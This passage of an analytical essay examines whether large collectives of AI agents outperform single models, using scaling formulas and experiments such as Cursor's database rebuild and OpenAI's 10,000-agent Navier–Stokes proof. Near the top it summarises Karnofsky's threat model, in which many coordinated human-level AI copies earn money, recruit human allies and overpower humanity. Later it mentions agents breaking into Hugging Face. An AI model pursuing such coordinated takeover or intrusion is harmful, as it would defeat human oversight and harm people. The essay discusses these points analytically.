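The experiment supports the claim that different perspectives help, but all these perspectives appeared in one running instance of one model. If a single model can generate its own critics, developers have less reason to build many AIs for the sake of variety. Evans and colleagues call the critics a society. By that definition, the picture of a single mind is almost automatically wrong, but Yudkowsky's self-improving AI would also count as a society if it argued with itself, so he would have no reason to disagree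 with them.

A model's internal critics all depend on the same weights, so if training left out an important fact or method, none of them can supply it. A separate model might, but how much it would help depends on how differently its developers trained it.

### Strength in numbers

Another version of the collective case needs neither diversity nor any ability beyond the human level. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that enough human-level AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer that had just finished training the first human-level AI would therefore already have the hardware for an enormous workforce:

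copies that can run for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky used forecasts of what training would require to estimate that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI. That many copies could earn money, write software, recruit human allies and plan together, even if none were cleverer than a capable person. Their number would make them dangerous, but only if they worked towards the same goal rather than as a labour force for rival customers.

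The number of copies also depends heavily on how much each one has to think. Karnofsky wrote before reasoning models became common. If a model needs a hundred times more computation to work at human level, the same hardware runs a hundredth as many copies. Better hardware and algorithms push the other way. The tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate is the rounded product of three trends:

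1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

Over ten years, the rounding makes a large difference. Without it, capacity would grow about 32 billion times instead of ten billion.

Spending is the trend least likely to last. If it grew 2.5-fold every year for ten years, it would increase about 9,500-fold. Even starting from $100 billion a year, well below what the industry already spends, the world would be spending nearly a quadrillion dollars a year on AI hardware, several times its present output. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy far larger. So the ten-billion figure partly depends on the transformation that such a population is supposed to cause.

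Genewein and colleagues also estimate that, regardless of spending, better hardware and algorithms should cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. Over ten years that comes to about a millionfold, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", in which work that today's AIs can do would become a cheap commodity even if the best models stopped improving. Some of the saving might go into larger models or AI research instead of more copies. If a human-level AI needed a thousand times as much computation as a current model, a millionfold improvement would still make it possible to run a thousand of them for every instance running today.

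So if developers can build an AI worth copying, there will probably be a very large number of copies. The arithmetic gives the number of copies, but not how much more a million of them would achieve than a thousand.

### A likely route or the only one?

Human history is incomplete evidence for the collective case. Groups of people have repeatedly outperformed individuals about as able as their members, but no individual has been as far above other people as people are above chimpanzees. The nearest comparison is between the two species, and it suggests that numbers can't always replace ability. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from each other, yet no number of them could design a bridge. Culture made people powerful because each person could already learn most of what others knew and pass it on. Similarly, a large population of AIs might be very powerful if its members are above some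 level of ability, but achieve little if they are below it.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay the DeepMind Institute published in September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) write that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, a more cautious claim than the one in *Science*. The governance adviser Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, reports their argument that much of the intelligence will lie in the rules and procedures that connect the agents, and that a well-organised system can often beat a single model that is nominally smarter. If so, organisation can make up for some difference in ability, though not necessarily a very large one. Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the *Science* essay and the study of reasoning models, so the three works represent one line of research more than three independent judgements.

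Genewein and colleagues, also at DeepMind, describe large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI. The routes can operate at the same time and reinforce each other, since cheaper computing allows both bigger models and more agents. Genewein's later essay, *What comes after AGI?* (2026), lists the collective route as "improving agent coordination", which emphasizes how well the agents work together.

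None of these writers shows that many AIs are necessary. Someone would have to identify a task that transformation requires and that a single system could not do, however much computing power it had. Acting in thousands of places at once is probably the best candidate, because factories, laboratories and power stations all need attention at the same time. That would make many running instances necessary, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom already allow for many instances in their picture of a single AI. The case for several different models is weaker and depends mostly on blind spots that one model couldn't correct in itself. None of the four arguments requires the AIs to have different owners or different goals.

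## How much does each extra agent add, in theory?

A developer with a thousand copies of an AI can divide one job among them, have them all try the same problem, have them vote on an answer, or let them discuss it. How much one more copy adds depends heavily on the method, and a simple formula for each method shows why.

### Dividing one job

Parts of any large job have to wait for other parts. Nobody can test a program before somebody has written it. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out how much such waiting limits a computer with many processors, and his reasoning carries over to agents. Let S be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and suppose one agent would need a day for the whole job. With N agents the sequential part still takes S days, while the rest takes (1 − S)/N days. So

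speedup = 1 / (S + (1 − S)/N)

| Sequential share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10.0 | 99.0 | 909 | 10,000 |

If 5% of the job is sequential, 100 agents work 16.8 times as fast as one. Adding another 900 raises that only to 19.6, and no number of agents can raise it above 20.

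The bottom row fits the earlier example of 10,000 experts, whose longest chain of steps took at most ten of their 100,000 expert-years, or 0.01%. A thousand AGIs at 100 times human speed would then need about 1.1 years, only slightly more than the one year they would need if the work could be divided perfectly. Projects that already employ thousands of people must have a small sequential share, or most of those people would have nothing to do. A project that depends on one difficult idea could have a much larger share.

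Speeding up the agents shortens the sequential part of the job, which adding more agents can't do. If every agent ran ten times as fast, the whole job would take a tenth of the time, whatever the value of S. In a large team, making each agent faster therefore helps more than adding agents.

Amdahl's formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the parallel work divides evenly. *SquidAgent* (2026), a method for deciding when agents should work in parallel, instead measures a parallel stage by the time its slowest worker takes. If nine agents need an hour each and the tenth needs three, the stage takes three hours. One agent would need twelve hours to do all the work, so ten agents are only four times as fast.

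*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) allows for imperfect coordination by multiplying N by an efficiency E. At 50% efficiency, 100 agents do as well as 50 perfectly coordinated ones, which gives a speedup of 14.5 when S is 5%. The limit stays at 20 as long as E doesn't change. But if coordination gets worse as the team grows, an extra agent can slow the job down.

The same work gives the rule that a customer should stop adding agents when the next one would cost more than its added speedup is worth. Suppose coordination is perfect, S is 5%, and a customer will pay for another agent only if it adds at least 0.1 to the speedup. The customer should stop at 43 agents, which together are 13.9 times as fast as one.

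These limits seem to apply to real language models. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports a test that varied how much the parts of a task depended on each other. Teams gained almost nothing on highly sequential tasks, and they stayed well below Amdahl's limit even on highly parallel ones.

### Trying the same problem many times

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

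1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The first attempt adds one percentage point to that chance, but the 101st adds only 0.37 points, because the agents have usually solved the problem by then. With p at 0.01%, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance of success. If p is zero for every copy, more attempts don't help.

An average success rate can hide problems that a model has no chance of solving. Suppose a model solves 1% of problems on its first attempt because it has a 2% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts at each problem will then solve about 43% of them, compared with 63% if the model had a 1% chance on every problem. Even a billion attempts won't solve more than half. Copies of one model are prone to this limit because they share blind spots.

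Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts at p = 1%, so about 10 are right and 990 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones would accept 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be right only about 9% of the time. More attempts would produce more accepted answers, but still only about 9% of them would be right. If the checker accepted only one wrong answer in a thousand, an accepted answer would be right about 91% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore suit mathematics with computer-checked proofs much better than, say, choosing an economic policy.

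When a checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the gain from each extra attempt shrinks quickly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) model the scores as a bell curve in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. For large N, the best of N attempts beats the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. Calculated exactly, the gain is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 attempts and 3.9 for 10,000, so making 100 times as many attempts adds about 1.4 standard deviations.

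The same money could pay for fewer, longer attempts. In tests of *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs that they work, the best balance between the number and length of attempts depended on the total budget. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling an agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, so the money was better spent on a second attempt.

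### Voting and shared mistakes

When nobody can check an answer, the agents can vote. In his jury theorem, the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is independently right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows, and approaches certainty. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a jury of three is right 65% of the time and a jury of 100 about 98%. If the voters are right less than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

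Voters who make the same mistakes add much less. Survey researchers have a similar problem, since ten people from one household tell them less than ten people from separate households. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard correction. The average of N independent judgements has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one judgement. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of r, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The effective number of agents is the size of the independent group whose average would vary by the same amount:

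effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With r at 0.1, 100 agents are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to 9.9. However many agents are added, the equivalent number stays below 1/r, or 10. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) gives an approximation for majority votes. By this approximation, a majority of 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if the voters were independent. With an unlimited number of voters, the majority would still be right only about 74% of the time.

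Copies of one model may be far more alike than that. When copies of a small Qwen model debated hard multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a correlation of 0.85, which limits the team to the equivalent of 1.2 independent agents. Teams that mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had a correlation of 0.54 and a limit of 1.9. These figures measure how often the agents gave the same answer, including the right one, so they are better evidence of how little the copies' answers varied than of how many mistakes they shared.

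Bertalanič and Fortuna also extend the formula to teams built from several models. Suppose the judgements of two copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two different models 0.1. A hundred copies of one model are worth 2.0 independent agents, while a hundred split evenly among five models are worth 5.4. Adding unlimited copies of those five models would raise this only to 5.6, whereas dividing a hundred copies among six models would raise it to 5.8.

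Discussion can make the agents less independent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each round of discussion removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If that share is 30% and the correlation starts at 0.1, two rounds raise the correlation to 0.56 and cut the limit from 10 independent agents to 1.8. This loss is worthwhile if agents mostly give up wrong answers, but not if they mostly follow the majority.

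The Kish formula describes the value of the copies' combined opinion, so it doesn't limit how much they can produce when they do different work. A thousand copies that each translate a different book produce a thousand translations, even if they all misread the same idiom.

### Keeping everyone informed

Each of N agents can talk to N − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives N(N − 1)/2 possible links: 45 for ten agents, 4,950 for 100 and about 500 billion for a million. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks made this point about human programmers and warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

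The number of links between agents doesn't measure the resources needed to use them, as Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They built a team in which specialists mostly communicated through a coordinator. The team called the model a third less often than another multi-agent system did, but used about four times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also completed 84% of the required work, while the other system completed 51%.

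A hierarchy sharply cuts the number of links between agents. If each manager handles ten agents, a thousand workers need 100 managers, ten senior managers and one agent at the top. Everyone except the top agent reports to one manager, so the 1,111 agents have 1,110 links, compared with 616,605 if they all talked to each other.

But this hierarchy loses information, because managers pass on summaries instead of full reports. If each summary had an 80% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail would have a 64% chance of reaching the top after two rounds of summarising. With a million workers there would be five rounds, and the chance would fall to 33%.

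Losing detail can be useful. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, runs large teams of agents in which planners never write code and each worker sees only one narrow piece of the job. The company thinks long-running single agents drift because they must track both the overall goal and the current detail. Its planners avoid this, but they depend on workers to report anything that should change the plan.

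A manager can also become a bottleneck. If it needs a minute to read a report and every agent reports once an hour, it can keep up with only 60 agents. Reading the reports is the kind of sequential work Amdahl described. When Wang and colleagues put a manager in charge of teams that had shared a forum, workers had to wait for instructions and learned of each other's findings only through the manager. On three tasks, the managed teams did worse than agents working alone.

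Agents that share a forum don't need a manager, and each needs only one link, to the forum. But if 1,000 agents each post once and read everything, they still do about a million readings in total. Once the group passes a certain size, its agents have to skip most posts, which loses information in another way.

AI teams may need fewer layers of managers than human teams do, so less detail would be lost as information moves up. If each manager could handle 1,000 agents instead of ten, a million workers would need two levels of management instead of six, and managers would summarise information only once before it reached the top.

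### More work, faster work and harder problems

"Achieving more" can mean doing more work, finishing a given job sooner or solving a problem that was previously out of reach. Extra agents help most reliably with the amount of work. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people who get a bigger computer tend to give it bigger jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which can take on more routine problems in the same time even when they can't finish one problem much sooner. If the sequential part takes up 5% of a team's schedule, 100 agents do 0.05 + 0.95 × 100, or about 95, times as much work as one agent in the same period, compared with the 16.8-fold speedup on a fixed job.

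Finishing sooner usually takes more computation. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, the team of agents in Claude's research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. A customer in a hurry might gladly pay for the extra tokens, but a developer with a fixed supply of chips would have to run fewer jobs.

Simple repetition fails on harder problems, but a team can sometimes make a problem easier by dividing it. If a proof has ten steps and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each one, the chance of getting all ten right in a single attempt is one in 10²⁰, so even a million agents would almost certainly fail. But if someone can state the steps separately and a computer can check each one, 1,000 short attempts per step, or 10,000 in total, have a 99.96% chance of finding all ten.

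One agent could also make those attempts in 69 days, at ten minutes each, while 1,000 agents could finish in under two hours if the steps didn't depend on each other. Dividing and checking the proof made it solvable, so the extra agents only saved time. To solve problems that one agent never could, a team needs some other way to raise the chance of success above zero, such as one member knowing a method that another lacks.

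Agents working together can still achieve much more than the same number working separately. On a task that involved writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof, the best of 100 lone agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment scored 19.0 points out of 100 on average. The best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8, with the same model and the same total working time. Team members shared their discoveries, so they could build on partial successes that a lone agent would have had to find for itself. The comparison doesn't include one agent working a hundred times as long, which might have built up the same discoveries in its own notes.

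### Could gains outpace the number of agents?

A team's output grows faster than its size only if its members become more productive as the team grows. If every doubling of the team made its members 10% more productive, output would rise 2.2-fold each time. After ten doublings, the team would be 1,024 times as large and would produce about 2,650 times as much.

Specialisation is the most likely source of such gains. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. A larger society could support narrower specialists, whose work freed up resources to support even more people. The researchers think collectives of AI agents might improve themselves in the same way, by reinvesting the resources they save.

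Suppose specialised agents can do the same work with 20% less computation. A budget that ran 100 agents now runs 125. If the larger team can specialise further and save another 20%, it grows to 156, and after ten such rounds to about 930. But this growth depends on how quickly the savings shrink, and if each round saves only half as large a percentage as the one before, the team levels off at about 154.

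AI agents may have less to gain from specialising than people do. A surgeon can't spend the same years training as a tax lawyer, but one general model can advise on both surgery and tax law. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI teams is often superficial, with the same general model following different instructions, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. They are unsure whether this will change. Cheap models trained for one narrow job could increase the savings from specialising.

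A convincing test would compare specialists with generalists in teams of 10, 100 and 1,000, giving both the same tools and the same total computation, including what they use for coordination. It would also hold the quality of the work constant. If specialisation produces increasing returns, the specialists' output per unit of computation should rise with team size. The researchers would then have to use the computation saved to run more agents, repeat the process several times and see whether each round saved as much as the last.

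## What have experiments with teams of AI agents found?

Researchers have tested teams of up to about thirty agents under controlled conditions and found that extra agents often added little and sometimes made the results worse. AI companies have put hundreds or thousands of agents on a single job, mainly to get the job done. These projects produced a working database and solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

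### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system combines their separate results. In a decentralised team, the agents talk to each other directly. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out work and checks it. A hybrid team also has a coordinator, but its other members can talk to each other.

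The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and operating a computer terminal. They tested 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a lone agent could use by itself.

| Task | Kind of team | Score relative to one agent |
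|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Sequential planning | All four kinds | −39% to −70% |

These are relative changes. If a lone agent scored 40 out of 100, a gain of 80.8% would raise the score to 72, and a loss of 70% would cut it to 12.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study a company's revenue while another reads the news about it. The planning game is harder to divide, because each step has to fit the steps before it. Amdahl's formula predicts only that extra agents won't speed up purely sequential work. In this experiment they also made the result worse, because dividing a fixed budget left each agent with less for its own reasoning, and the agents had to rely on short messages about what the others had done.

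Teams whose agents worked independently also amplified errors in their working 17.2 times, because nobody caught one agent's mistake before it reached the final answer. Teams with a coordinator checking the work still amplified errors 4.4 times, but on financial analysis the benefits of dividing the work evidently outweighed this problem.

Teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the lone agent scored above 45%. If this pattern holds, teams will be worthwhile for fewer existing tasks as AI models improve. But developers can move on to harder tasks, and they mostly want large teams for problems that a lone agent usually fails to solve. The 45% threshold is rough, since the statistical model that produced it explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The same model was much better at identifying the best design, which it did correctly for 87% of the configurations that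 Kim and colleagues held out to test it.

### Copies that think alike

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested larger teams of up to 30 agents on questions with known answers. Most of their models were small, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The agents answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading what the others had written.

On 724 hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic, 30 debating agents gave no more variety of answers than one agent. The main reason was that the correlation between the agents' answers was already about 0.97 before the debate began, which left hardly any disagreement for debate to remove.

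Mathematical word problems left more room for disagreement, because an agent could write any number as its answer. The correlation started at 0.51, and debate raised it to 0.78. Thirty agents that debated were as varied as about 1.8 independent agents, while thirty that revised their answers alone were as varied as about six. But the extra variety was largely different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored answers only as right or wrong, the team without debate also reached a fixed ceiling.

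In a kind of placebo test, one experiment showed some agents their colleagues' real answers, others their own previous answer presented as a colleague's, and others answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering an answer raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, but the difference between real debate and self-correction was at most three points. On word problems, even the unrelated answers worked about as well as an agent's own. Much of the benefit that people credit to debate therefore seems to come from reconsidering an answer, which a single agent can do alone.

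Bertalanič and Fortuna summarise their results in an extension of the Kish formula that lets the correlation change with the size of the team:

effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

Here c sets how strong the correlation is, and β sets how quickly it falls as the team grows. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Kish's. The researchers fitted the formula to teams of up to five and used it to predict the results for teams of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12%. On the word problems without debate, β was about 0.25 and c was as low as 0.33, which makes 30 agents equivalent to 5.9 independent ones. If the formula held for much larger teams, 1,000 agents would be equivalent to about 17.

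Mixing different models was the only change the researchers tried that got a team past its ceiling. Cutting the number of discussion rounds, or the number of other agents whose responses each agent read, did not help a team do so. This supports the case for diversity, although the mixed teams described earlier made modest gains.

In some settings, adding agents lowers accuracy. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one to eight copies of a model discussed a question. Each copy had its own personality, beliefs and expertise, and read everything the others had written before adding its own view. After three rounds, the first copy wrote the final answer. Small models never gained from this. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise with the first few agents and then fall as more were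 added.

A larger team also has a longer conversation to read, and the length alone might worsen the model's answers. Li and colleagues tested this by adding meaningless text to the shorter conversations until all were the same length. Scores still rose and then fell as agents were added. In abstract algebra, for instance, the larger Qwen model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

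The experiment used only 17 questions in each subject, and the researchers ran each configuration three times, so the three scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. A difference of four or six answers could easily be chance. The larger Llama model's drop of 27 percentage points on logical reasoning, between one agent and eight, is less likely to be chance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that adding agents to an unstructured conversation can lower accuracy, but weak evidence about the best number of agents.

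Cost can also start to rise faster than the number of agents. Wu and colleagues had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell until the teams had about eight members and then rose. But token counts don't measure the quality of the software, so they don't show whether the larger teams built something better for the extra money.

### Rebuilding a database

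Cursor's teams are much larger and stay on one job for hours. An earlier version of the system built a web browser that worked but fell far short of a polished product. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a 2026 test in which the company had both that version and a redesigned one rebuild SQLite, a database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual, but not the original code, its tests or internet access.

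Cursor measured progress with a test suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents that the suite existed. It ran the old and new teams with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new teams passed 73% to 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones. All the new teams eventually passed every test.

The difference was clearest when both teams used the model Grok 4.5. The old team saved changes to the code about 70 times as fast as the new one, but much of this activity was agents interfering with each other's work. Cursor stopped the run after less than two hours.

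| With Grok 4.5 | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting changes | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old team's 54 packages included three for SQL, a language for querying databases, because planners who didn't know about each other had designed the same component more than once. When a file became popular, agents kept adding to it and their edits conflicted. At least 1,173 agents had worked on the file with the worst conflicts.

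Cursor fixed such problems much as a company would. Planners now record their decisions in shared documents, and no two planners are allowed to decide the same question. When two agents make conflicting changes, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict. Workers can flag a bloated file, which blocks further changes to it until another agent splits it up. Agents also record anything unexpected in a short guide for later agents.

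Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models or saw different parts of the record. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but that a mix caught more than any one kind alone. He suspects that this variety was a major reason for the quality of the results.

None of these changes made the underlying models more capable, so the experiment is good evidence that coordination matters separately from the number and ability of the agents. Poor coordination also made the finished code longer. With the same mix of models, led by Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old and new teams both eventually passed the full test suite, but the old team's database engine was 64,305 lines long and the new team's was 9,908.

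Costs varied much more than quality. The most expensive of the new runs cost $10,565 and used GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker. The cheapest cost $1,339, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a less expensive model, Composer 2.5, as worker. In that run, the workers cost $411 in total, while the planner accounted for about two-thirds of the bill despite producing a small share of the tokens. Lin concludes that a large task needs a leading model at only a few points, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. A population of AIs organized this way would have a few very able members and many cheaper ones, so it wouldn't fit neatly into either "many AGIs" or "many superintelligences".

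The experiment compares two ways of organising a team, so it can't show how much better a team is than one agent. Lin mentions further runs in which Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked "on their own", but this seems to mean that one model filled every role in the team, and Cursor graded those runs only informally. He suspects that the teams benefit more from each agent's narrow focus than from having many agents work at once. If he is right, a single agent might do nearly as well, though much more slowly, by working on one piece of the task at a time and clearing its memory after each.

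### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates teams on jobs whose steps depend on each other and scores each run in two ways. Coverage is the share of steps the team finishes, and the best score is the value of the best step it reaches. Coverage is the relevant measure for rebuilding a database, because every part has to work. In a search for a mathematical proof, the best score matters more, because one successful attempt is enough even if thousands of others fail.

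The largest publicised search of this kind concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down, along with a version checked by computer in the programming language Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the proof to a group of 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company's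 executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of the work. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They then set their new model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents did this work, each sent an average of 270 messages and wrote about 13 million tokens.

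The agents worked in separate groups and communicated only within their own group, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, a commentary on the project. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and write new instructions. During the run, the company switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

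OpenAI had also included some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with no outside force acting on the fluid. About 100 agents solved it in 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from. If work on both problems began at the same time, the remaining step took about 38 hours.

This is the closest the project came to testing a smaller team, and it makes the figure of 10,000 harder to interpret. A hundred agents may have made the decisive advance, with the rest only speeding up the work that built on it. Or the last step may have required too wide a search for a hundred agents. OpenAI could find out by giving 100 agents the same model, the Euler solution and as many tokens as the large team used. At GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which Willison uses for comparison, 130 billion tokens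 would cost about $6.5 million.

The model had also improved. OpenAI told reporters it was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" and cited this improvement as one reason for starting the project. Because the company increased both the number of agents and the ability of the model, we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. OpenAI set the same model to work on the other Millennium problems in the same effort, but announced a solution to only one of the Millennium problems, so many agents and a very able model weren't enough to solve the rest in those few days.

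The 88 hours aren't a reliable measure of what the team could do unaided, either. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex extensively. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and the rumours that OpenAI heard were about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of this work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. But it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Willison also suggests that knowing a solution exists may be enough to persuade somebody to spend millions of dollars looking for it. A team that has heard such a rumour can choose where to direct its effort better than one that doesn't know whether the problem can be solved.

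### Speed or intelligence?

In Naam's terms, the proof could be an achievement of speed. At the same pace, a single agent would have needed 10,000 times 88 hours, or about 100 years, to write as many tokens. It might have needed far fewer tokens, though, because separate groups probably repeated much of each other's work.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's attempt to measure this kind of waste. In Ord's analysis, a team of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member of the team used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time. More generally, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists see a similar loss in human research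 and call it "stepping on toes".

Ord's ratio gives a rough idea of what a lone agent would have needed for Navier–Stokes. Going from one agent to 10,000 takes four tenfold steps, so the team would be worth

3⁴ to 5⁴ = 81 to 625

times one agent's work over the same 88 hours. One agent would then need between ten months and six years. This takes a ratio far beyond the four-agent team in Ord's example and applies it to a problem that may be quite different. But it shows that a team can waste most of its tokens and still be well worth having when the alternative is to wait for years.

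A lone agent might also fail to use the extra time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model earlier in 2026, has a context window of a million tokens, and the average agent on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote 13 times as much. Once an agent fills its window, it has to continue from a summary of its work. Ord thinks this could reduce the benefit of thinking for longer, and that large teams might then compete with a lone agent even when both use the same total number of tokens. He isn't sure, because members of a team also have to rely on summaries of each other's work.

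Naam argues against large gains in intelligence by comparing how much adding agents helps in experiments and in theoretical models of self-improving AI. He measures the gains in both relative to the improvement from one agent to ten. At 100 agents, the experimental gains are already far below the theoretical ones. When he extends both curves to a billion agents, they are orders of magnitude apart. He calls the diminishing returns among the strongest he has looked at, and says that gains on harder problems may stop altogether.

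The comparison is a fair reason to doubt that a billion AI researchers would do a billion times as much as one. But the experimental curve is extrapolated to a billion agents from tests with far smaller teams, and those tests reflect how people organised the agents at the time. Naam accepts that better ways of dividing problems could change the curve. He plans to revise his view as evidence comes in, and predicts what newly released data from Anthropic will show.

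Cursor's experiment suggests that such improvements can be large, since reorganising the agents saved a run that had been failing because of conflicts. Clark, writing two weeks before Naam, expected the returns to extra agents to rise as developers learn to coordinate them. He cites the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face as a case where a group achieved more than its members would have separately.

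AI may also learn to do the organising. Mollick, who teaches managers and researches management, writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he had expected people to spend years working out how to structure teams of agents. He now thinks organising work is one more skill that models learn as they improve. But a more capable model can work less well in a team until somebody adapts the team to it. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol in the database experiment, but went back to GPT-5.5 because the new model set off runaway spirals that the others hadn't. Lin thinks this happened because the new model was sensitive to the wording of its instructions and there wasn't enough time to adjust them.

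The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the limits of teams matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. That is a reasonable doubt about the pace of progress, but Smith also concedes most of Naam's point by attributing the gains to better models rather than larger teams.

### How far the evidence reaches

The small experiments and the large projects conflict less than their headlines suggest. Kim and colleagues also found large gains where work divides well, and Cursor's old team of agents also did worse as conflicts between them increased. A computer could also check the Navier–Stokes proof, whereas the multiple-choice tests had no such check, so the agents could outvote a good answer.

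The controlled studies deserve more weight on whether adding identical copies helps with a short question, because they varied one thing at a time. They provide much less evidence about jobs that last for days. Bertalanič and Fortuna, and Li and colleagues, mainly used models far weaker than today's best, and even the commercial models in Kim and colleagues' first experiments are now old. Experiments with agents that can't reliably finish an hour's work alone are unlikely to show what a thousand better agents could do in a week.

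The large projects used much stronger models on much harder work, so they are better evidence of what big teams can now achieve. But they don't compare the team with one agent that has the same total computing power. Companies also choose which projects to publicise, so failures are rarely reported. Wang and colleagues' proof-writing experiment is still the closest to a fair comparison. Cooperation worked better than separate attempts, but the experiment didn't test a lone agent working for longer.

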